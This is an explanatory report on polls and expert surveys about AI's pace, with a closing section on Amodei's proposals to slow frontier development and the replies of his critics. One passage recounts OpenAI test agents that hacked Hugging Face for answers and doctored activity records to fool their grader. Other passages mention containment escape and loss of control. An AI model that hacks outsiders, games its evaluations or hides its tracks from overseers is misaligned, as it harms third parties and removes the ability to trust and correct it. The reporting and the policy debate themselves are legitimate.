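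The obvious reply to the competition argument is to bind the rival to the same rules. In the seven-country study, respondents in five countries preferred international to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans showed no clear preference, though these are the two countries whose agreement would matter most. The American average, near 50%, could mean that most Americans don't mind either way, or that they are split between firm supporters and firm opponents.

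Distrust of China may make some Americans reluctant to support limits on AI. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI development. In focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in 2026, some men also worried that nothing would bind China.

### How far arguments and information move people

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tested arguments about China in an experiment conducted before ChatGPT's release. All participants first read that an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. One argued that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other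 quoted Stephen Hawking on AI for the good of all humanity.

The call to stay ahead of China barely changed people's views. Only Musk's warning had a marked effect, reducing agreement that the US should invest more in military AI by 27%. Hawking's warning about the same war had no such effect, so the Musk result may be partly due to chance. Many people also saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Respondents' answers on whether to invest more in military AI were almost unrelated to their answers on whether to work with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

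This experiment shows that one more argument about China has little effect. It doesn't measure the effect of the first mention, because even the comparison group had read about the arms race. The early before-and-after test by America's New Majority Project, a partisan sponsor, comes closer to measuring it. Support for limits on AI development fell by 16 points after the prompt about China. The project reported no comparison group, so 16 points is probably the upper limit of the effect of mentioning China. Nobody seems to have run a randomised version of this test in 2025 or 2026.

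*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment conducted in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement from an imaginary politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about automation and AI, while a control group read nothing. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that figure by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6, to about 61%. The optimistic politician promised to keep the country at the cutting edge of technology, which resembles the competition argument but names no rival.

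Such small shifts are surprising because people who know little about a subject might be expected to be easy to persuade. Fewer than a quarter of the control group picked the right answer out of three when asked how systems like ChatGPT work, which is worse than guessing. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* describes another experiment, in which news about how technology would affect jobs also changed people's views on regulation only modestly. Perhaps people's attitudes to AI rest on broader feelings about work and technology, which a few paragraphs won't change.

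Getting people to act is even harder. Battiston and colleagues offered respondents a choice of three real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The low signing rate fits the American midterms, in which many voters disliked AI but hardly any named it as the issue that decided their vote.

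The subject of a message also matters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. The risk of human extinction had the least, in every demographic group. Warnings of future catastrophe may be more persuasive if they cite a real incident. In focus groups described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some participants dismissed such warnings as scaremongering. For a second round, the firm replaced references to Musk, Altman and Amodei with a plain account of an incident that summer involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new version was much more persuasive.

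Most participants had not heard of the incident before, and many were horrified. Low awareness of the incident may help explain why YouGov found the same share of Americans worried about AI's pace before and after the summer.

Focus groups are a poor substitute for a deliberative poll or a citizens' assembly, in which a representative group hears balanced briefings, questions experts and debates the subject before answering. Engagious presented only one side to its participants because it was looking for a script that would build support for regulation. Their reactions show that new facts can alarm people, but not that well-informed people would agree with experts. In the seven-country study, respondents who answered three factual questions about AI correctly preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else. This is only weak evidence of what well-informed people would think, because the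 questions were easy (one asked which of several companies works on AI) and people could answer them without having weighed the arguments.

### Who other countries think is ahead

People in other countries also think that China leads in AI. In June 2026 the consultancy Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, respondents in 11 of them, including Canada, Britain and France, put China ahead of the US in AI capability and innovation. The answers reflect reputation, since few respondents can have compared the models.

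Trust followed a different order, with models from people's own country first, Japanese models second and American models just behind. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. GZERO Media (2026) does not list China among the countries Public First polled, so the results probably leave out the people most likely to trust Chinese models.

Most people in the poll who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. This gives little support to the idea that safety regulation might help a country's exports because foreign customers avoid models from countries with lax rules. Price and usefulness may matter more than trust, at least to people choosing a chatbot for themselves. A government choosing a supplier for its army or health service would presumably be more demanding.

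GZERO Media reports that just over a third of the poll's respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose geopolitical rivalry, immigration or energy security.

Britons' worries about AI centre on jobs. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) covers surveys of the public, young people, students and employers in April 2026. *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that seven in ten worried about the economic effects of AI-driven job losses, and that most expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Many young people apparently like the technology but still fear for their jobs. The Next Web gives a net positive score for AI of 46% among Britons aged 18 to 24, down from 62% in 2023.

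Mixed feelings about AI are also common in other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. A country's optimism about AI is therefore weak evidence that its people want AI to develop faster.

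### Chinese attitudes to AI's pace

China is usually among the most optimistic countries in these surveys. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. The essay traces part of this apparent enthusiasm to the 1990s, when more than 24 million workers lost their jobs in state enterprises while others grew rich. Many Chinese people concluded that big economic changes are unstoppable and that anyone who fails to adapt gets left behind. Someone who thinks this way may call AI beneficial because she enjoys using it or because she is afraid of missing out, and most survey questions don't separate the two reasons. In one survey the essay cites, 95% were willing to accept AI, but 49% believed it would replace jobs.

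Questions about a pause come closer to measuring what people think of AI's pace. In April 2024, China Brief's *Survey* (2024) asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities whether they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. About 35% agreed and 43% disagreed. In American polls a year earlier, 51% to 61% supported a pause. Because the pause would have been worldwide, the students can't have opposed it for fear that American labs would keep going. But American labs were ahead at the time, and some students may not have wanted to keep China in second place.

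An earlier survey by the Center for Long-term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, also found limited support for pausing AI research but strong support for regulating AI. Only 27% of its respondents favoured a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6% favoured pausing all research on large models. But 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. The students gave similar answers, and 85% said the government should regulate AI. Like American respondents, the Chinese respondents accepted rules more readily than a halt.

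These answers may not reflect wider Chinese opinion, because students at China's two most prestigious universities are not typical of the country and have more reason than most to expect good careers in AI. Chinese respondents may also use rating scales differently. In the seven-country study, they rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to a tendency to give high ratings rather than to greater support. Asking respondents to choose between two proposals avoids that problem, because they can't favour both.

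People under an authoritarian government may also hide their real opinions. The students answered anonymously, but they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. They strongly supported regulation, and 61% doubted that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the US. China Brief notes that both views matched the government's position. Fear may have led more students to express those views. It may also have led fewer to say they wanted a pause, since the government was helping Chinese labs compete with Western ones. In that case, the true share who wanted a pause may have been higher than the reported 35%.

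## Surveys of experts compared with the public

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is, at least in the United States. They are also more likely to expect a serious accident. The two views are compatible, but they make it hard for either side of the debate over slowing AI to claim that experts as a group support it.

### Where experts and the public differ

For Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), McClain, Kennedy and colleagues asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions between August and October 2024. They recruited the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

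| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
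| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts were far more hopeful than the public about what AI would do, but they were hardly more trusting of the people in charge of it, and they did not want less regulation. About 56% of experts and six in ten adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far. People who cite the experts' optimism as a reason to leave AI companies alone omit these results on trust and regulation.

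The experts who replied may not be typical of people who work on AI, and Pew did not weight their answers. Among them, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. About three-quarters of the experts must have been men to produce the overall figure of 56%. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, which would still leave a gap of more than 30 points with the public.

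The public has not become more positive about AI since then. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 16% expected AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. Another 31% thought the impact would be equally positive and negative, and 13% were not sure. The share expecting a positive impact was 17% in 2024, but Pew asked then about the United States rather than "society", so the one-point difference means little.

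### Hope and accidents in a forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting experts' forecasts since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts. *Introducing LEAP* lists them as 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute chose experts for their eminence, so most of the computer scientists and economists are professors, many of them at leading universities. It also asks the same questions of 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

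The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years. The institute surveyed them in April and May 2026. Its experts were about as optimistic as Pew's, but about two-thirds of both experts and the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

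A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a major harm event by the end of 2050, meaning one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

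The two views are compatible because the bar for a major harm event is low. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, but hardly anyone concludes that aviation has done more harm than good. Both views also follow from expecting AI to become powerful, since people who think it will remain a modest tool have less reason to expect either large benefits or major harm. In the panel's first three surveys, the public predicted less progress than experts did in 71% of comparable forecasts. In the 2026 survey on AI's impact, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median member of the public expected this in 2037.

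Most of these experts expect AI to do good, which is harder to reconcile with their worst forecasts. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert sees a 10% chance that it will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. When asked about AI's overall impact, the experts may be describing the most likely outcome and leaving out unlikely disasters.

If progress is slow, the median expert's figure falls to 2%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because society has less time to adapt. That supports the case for slowing down, but the difference between 10% and 2% does not measure what a slowdown would achieve, because the institute's scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030 but not why progress was fast or slow. A world where AI has stalled for technical reasons may be safer than one where governments are holding it back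 and companies are trying to get around them.

These forecasts may also be out of date. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI models would solve 14% of the hard problems in a programming test by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. If experts are still underestimating AI's progress, they may also be underestimating its benefits and its accidents.

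Members of the public on the panel are much more hopeful than those Pew surveyed (42% against 16%), and this seems to be mainly because different kinds of people took part. Most of the panel's public members are what *Introducing LEAP* calls "especially engaged" participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, which can correct for differences such as too many graduates but not for too many people who enjoy answering questions about AI.

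Pew's respondents could also choose a neutral answer or "not sure", and 44% did. Among those who gave a positive or negative answer, 29% were positive, still well below 42%, so the answer options can't explain the whole difference. Pew's figure better reflects what the average American thinks, and the panel probably understates how far apart experts and the public are.

### What experts expect of governments and rivals

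In spring 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, received 362 responses to a survey of its members and of foreign-policy institutes abroad. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80% expected the world's AI rules to have little coherence by 2035. Only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping up with AI.

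About 46% of respondents expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Few chose anything in between. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the first group expects better models to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the second expects technical breakthroughs to make better models cheap.

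The competition argument depends on which group is right. If only the US and China can build the best models, an agreement between them might be enough to slow development without either falling behind. If dozens of countries can, such an agreement would leave out most of the countries able to undermine it. A long American lead would also be unlikely in that case, with or without a slowdown. The narrow majority expecting wide diffusion depends heavily on respondents' ages. Only 32% of those aged 65 and over expected capability to stay concentrated, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49.

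Respondents thought a US-China agreement was the most likely route to binding international rules. More than 70% said a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. The forecasting panel's answers suggest that such an accident may not happen by CFR's date of 2035. The panel's experts put the chance of a major harm event by 2050 at 62%, and thought that if one happened, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. That implies about a 30% chance by 2035, and many such events would be too small to influence the US or Chinese government.

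The panel's median expert nonetheless gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US order against two Anthropic models came just after the survey closed, but it did not count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

Experts also doubt that rapid AI progress would be good for democracies. If AI advances rapidly, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts who expected more such cases thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. This complicates the argument that the US should move quickly on AI to protect democracy from China.

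### Whether experts want AI to slow down

Gallup asked the public to choose between safety rules and faster AI development. Nobody appears to have asked AI experts the same question, so it is unknown whether they would favour the rules by as wide a margin. Pew asked experts a related question and found that most fear too little regulation, but it did not ask what they would give up for more regulation.

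*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI professionals, two-thirds of them academics, about when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Most AI safety researchers wanted it "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry gave more varied answers. There was little consensus within any group. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry and about 10 in AI safety, which is too few to establish what either profession thinks.

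*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split over whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if crossed. Almost all preferred measures that would make the companies' work more transparent. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject.

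In one case, AI researchers and the public did answer the same question about a ban, though it concerned only AI systems with subjective experience, or consciousness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that, on a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement, researchers clearly opposed a government ban (an average of −0.91), while the public was close to neutral (−0.13). Researchers did want developers to adopt safeguards now (0.79). Conscious AI is an unusual case, but the researchers' preference for safeguards over a ban resembles the results of the interviews and of American polls that offered the public rules as well as a halt.

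The most prominent call for restraint from inside the industry is the petition "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, had signed it when it appeared on 28 July 2026. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that it would be possible to slow down later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

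The petition shows what its signers were willing to endorse, but not what share of AI workers agree, because the signers chose themselves and nobody recorded the views of those who didn't sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi takes the petition as proof that many employees of the major labs are terrified of what automated research may bring. More than a thousand signatures do show that concern is common, but people sign petitions for various reasons.

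Employers' involvement makes the signatures even harder to interpret. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some employees may have found it easier to sign a text that their chief executive supported, and others may have wanted a stronger one. The signers also accepted that no lab could realistically slow down alone. They agree with the competition argument on that point, but conclude that governments should coordinate a slowdown rather than rule it out.

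### Divisions by field and employer

The forecasting panel has found little sign that economists doubt AI or that company staff oversell it, despite their reputations for doing so. In its first three surveys, the institute made 408 pairwise comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

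Disagreement within each profession is much greater than disagreement between groups. The most optimistic quarter of experts thought AI-discovered drugs would make up at least half of sales from newly approved drugs in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter put the figure at 10% or less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also found that differences between groups were small compared with differences within them. The experts in that study disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

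In 2025 the heads of AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI within a few years, much sooner than the median panellist did. They may be right, since AI has progressed faster than the panel forecast in some cases, but their predictions are a poor summary of expert opinion.

Experts' views differ more by employer when the question is about trust in companies. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading labs that automated research would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Lab researchers may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, or they may be influenced by colleagues who expect such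 growth, and it is hard to tell which from 25 interviews.

### Why experts are more hopeful

Knowing less about AI does not seem to fully explain why the public is more pessimistic than experts. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 40% to 48%, according to Pew Research Center. Chatbot use rose from about a third of adults to about half, though Pew changed the wording of that question. Yet the public's expectations of AI stayed as low as before. More knowledge can also make people more pessimistic. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

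RAND found that people familiar with AI care more about American leadership, which offers some support for the idea that learning about AI makes people more enthusiastic about it. But respondents rated their own familiarity, and people who like AI probably spend more time learning about it. Wanting the US to lead is also different from expecting AI to do good, since someone who thinks AI is dangerous may want their own country to control it.

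Three-quarters of Pew's experts expected to benefit personally from AI, so financial interest may have shaped their answers. It may well explain why company staff trust companies more than academics do, but it is a weaker explanation for optimism about AI as a whole, because people outside the industry are just as hopeful. The panel's superforecasters, who earned their places by predicting geopolitical events, were more optimistic than the AI experts. Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) surveyed global strategists in late 2024, few of whom probably had AI products to sell, and reports that 58% expected AI to be good for global affairs over the next ten years.

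Strategists, AI researchers and successful forecasters probably have better job prospects than the average worker. That would fit the seven-country experiment, in which people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation. It would also fit Pew's finding that the public is more than twice as likely as experts to worry about job loss. Experts are not safe from job loss either, since about half or more of them expected fewer jobs for software engineers, but a well-paid engineer can usually afford a longer job search than a cashier can.

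People can have different fears about work even when their forecasts are similar. Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected only a small fall in the share of people in the labour force by 2030, in line with an ageing population. The groups still wanted different policies. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. The public supported all three policies. People who might need a guaranteed job have more reason to want one, although some economists may oppose a job guarantee because they doubt it would work.

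Trust in institutions can't explain much of the gap between experts and the public. The two groups differed by 39 points in their optimism about AI's effect on the country, but by only 4 points in their distrust of companies and 9 in their distrust of the government. There is also no sign that rising public trust will narrow the gap. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of the public with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%, while distrust of companies stayed at 59%.

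Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, tested whether experts and the public want different things by surveying 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Participants each rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. On a scale from −100 to 100, experts saw less risk than the public (19.3 against 34.7) and more benefit (15.3 against −5.2). Both groups' average rating for overall value was negative, at −4.0 for experts and −19.7 for the public.

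The researchers then estimated how far people's verdicts depended on the risks and benefits they saw:

- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

An extra ten points of perceived risk lowered the public's verdict by 3.6 points and the experts' by only 2.0. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight, which looks like a difference in values. But this explains little of the gap between the average verdicts. The public was more negative mainly because it saw more risk and less benefit in the same scenarios. Putting the public's ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives −20.1, almost exactly the public's actual verdict, because the experts' lower starting point cancels out the smaller weight they give to risk.

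Values may still affect what people see as a risk. The samples also differed, since the experts came partly from the researchers' own networks and were younger and mostly male. In Pew's survey, male experts were much more hopeful than female experts, although both had careers in AI.

The German public also thought AI was more likely to escape human control or destroy humanity than the experts did. But in the American forecasting panel, the public thought a major accident was less likely than the experts did. This difference may be partly because the panel's public members were unusually engaged, but the questions also concerned very different events. Many people may fear a single, final disaster without thinking much about the failures of power grids and computer networks that experts consider more likely.

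## The safety argument for slowing and the competition argument against it

Many AI experts expect the technology to do good but also think that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic holds both views, and his two essays on pacing are probably the most detailed case for slowing down that the head of a leading AI company has made. His opponents make the competition argument, question his motives or doubt the danger. Amodei accepts much of the competition argument, so he and his critics disagree mainly about how much slowing competition allows.

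### Amodei's plan

In 2023 Amodei saw little point in a pause because he didn't know what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that year were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much. Amodei compares studying their alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments in the summer of 2026 changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

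The break-in happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents communicated through a software repository that their test environments shared, and hacked Hugging Face in search of answers. They then altered records of their activity to trick the program that graded them. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* reports that they carried out about 17,600 operations and that Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. Nobody was hurt. Amodei worries that a later swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

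He argues that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. His plan for gaining that time has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

Each frontier company would embed outside evaluators, giving them desks, badges, laptops and most of the access its own risk assessors have. The evaluators would check both the finished models and how the company trains them. Without such checks, no company could know whether its rivals were keeping to an agreed pace. The idea comes from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to this step at once.

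Under coordination among democracies, companies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. CzechCrunch describes checkpoints tied to what a model can do. For example, a model that could escape ordinary containment would need certification before its developer went further. Competitors who agree on how fast to develop their products may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to oversee the talks and grant an exemption. He would prefer regulation to a voluntary deal because it would also bind companies that don't want to cooperate.

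*Coordination with authoritarian states.* The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists four levels of possible agreement with China, in rising order: a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, testing before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause. Amodei told CBS that verification would have to be "ironclad" because pulling ahead brings military advantages. The Business Times' *'Whoever wins AI wins'* quotes him on whether a deal is possible: "Honestly, I don't know if it's possible. But we should try."

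Until China agrees, Amodei would let American companies slow down only by the amount of their lead. He would protect that lead with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants action against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and unauthorised distillation, in which a company cheaply trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. He hopes to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which would give both sides more room to negotiate limits.

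The timescales in this plan are hard to reconcile. If American companies took 18 months to make 12 months' progress, a rival that kept its pace would gain six months on them. The US could therefore take an extra year or two without falling behind only if it led by that much or its rival also slowed down. Chip controls might eventually create that lead or slow the rival, but Amodei thinks they will take three to five years to work, and he expects the dangerous swarm within six to twelve months. For now, his rule probably permits a slowdown of only some months.

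### From the essay to a law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei had already proposed binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Anthropic also published research on recursive self-improvement that month. In a later statement, quoted by thezvi, the company said this research pointed to the need for tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development. Such tools would give governments the option of slowing AI without committing them to use it.

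The essay of 30 November proposes a law with five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) give the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test models for national-security risks.
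3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models.
5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The June proposal dealt mainly with release, whereas the fourth and fifth principles would limit the speed of development. Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the fourth, with a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November until at least January. The main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.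 Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. Not every company was slowing down. The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Amodei's rivals welcomed the September essay. Within a day Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Hassabis also backed Amodei, as did Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business and posted, "Dario is right." Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, and Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's National Economic Council, called the proposed steps "actually pretty sensible". But The New Indian Express points out that the endorsements were easy to give, since none of them named a rate. In August, a month before Musk's post, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI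 company had telephoned Trump to stop a proposed self-regulator for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs.

### Whether companies need a law to slow down

Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which David Sacks tells the companies to go ahead and slow down. He gives two reasons why they need no law to do so. The first is that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and, by their own account, their lead is growing. The second is that they have commercial reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack by their models would expose them to huge lawsuits and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably.

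This argument works best for harm to customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed an outsider, and OpenAI's customers had no reason to pay more to prevent that. Liability covers outsiders, but only after the damage is done, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's answer, which is to keep full liability and add regulation.

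Sacks is partly right, because Anthropic asked nobody's permission for its delay. But the delay also shows how little one company is likely to do alone. Amodei wants a year or two, yet he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Sacks's advice is also hard to reconcile with the competition argument. The day after he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, he warned on CBS that China would "race ahead" if the US paused all development, as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports. China would gain as much from a voluntary slowdown as from a compulsory one of the same length, so anyone who welcomes a voluntary one must think the US can tolerate some delay.

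### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks also objects that Amodei's rules would protect Anthropic from competitors. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) supports this point with the example of American airlines, which gained control of their regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board. In 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier. Audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb and a start-up can't, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does.

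The choice of evaluators adds to the suspicion. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as a suitable evaluator. According to The American Conservative, METR takes no money from AI companies but has received some from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Few start-ups could pay $200 million a year if a law required evaluation on that scale.

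Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge. The June proposal would test only models above a threshold of computing power, so a start-up would be exempt until it trained very large models, when audits would probably be a small share of its costs. In November Amodei also said that a federal law should leave states free to pass stricter ones, and that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite. The New Indian Express adds that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and that companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. That is weaker evidence, because a different agency might enforce these rules.

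The most convincing part of the charge is that Anthropic's evaluators are there at its invitation and on its terms, whereas bank examiners work for the supervisor. The government could employ the evaluators instead, which would answer much of the objection without changing the limits on pace. Amodei's financial interest is a good reason to check how he has designed the rules, but it is weak evidence about whether swarms of agents are dangerous.

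Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for similar reasons but doesn't share Sacks's faith in the market. He agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, and thinks a few unrestrained companies competing for customers and investors will produce the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning and has told investors of a possible $30 trillion market.

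### Whether the risks are overblown

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has dismissed the risks as overblown, and Trump told him in a phone call during a conference that robots would not take over the world. Neither man gave much of an argument in his published remarks, but others have. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and it did no great harm. The argument is that if people who sound the alarm about each new model have been wrong before, they should have to show evidence before the government restricts an industry.

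Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, makes a better argument in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. He was not surprised that OpenAI's model hacked, because the company had trained it to be persistent, told it to hack, and run many copies of it. He thinks that going from there to human extinction is a "very, very big jump". He adds that even if agents broke into a bank, banks are good at detecting and reversing fraud.

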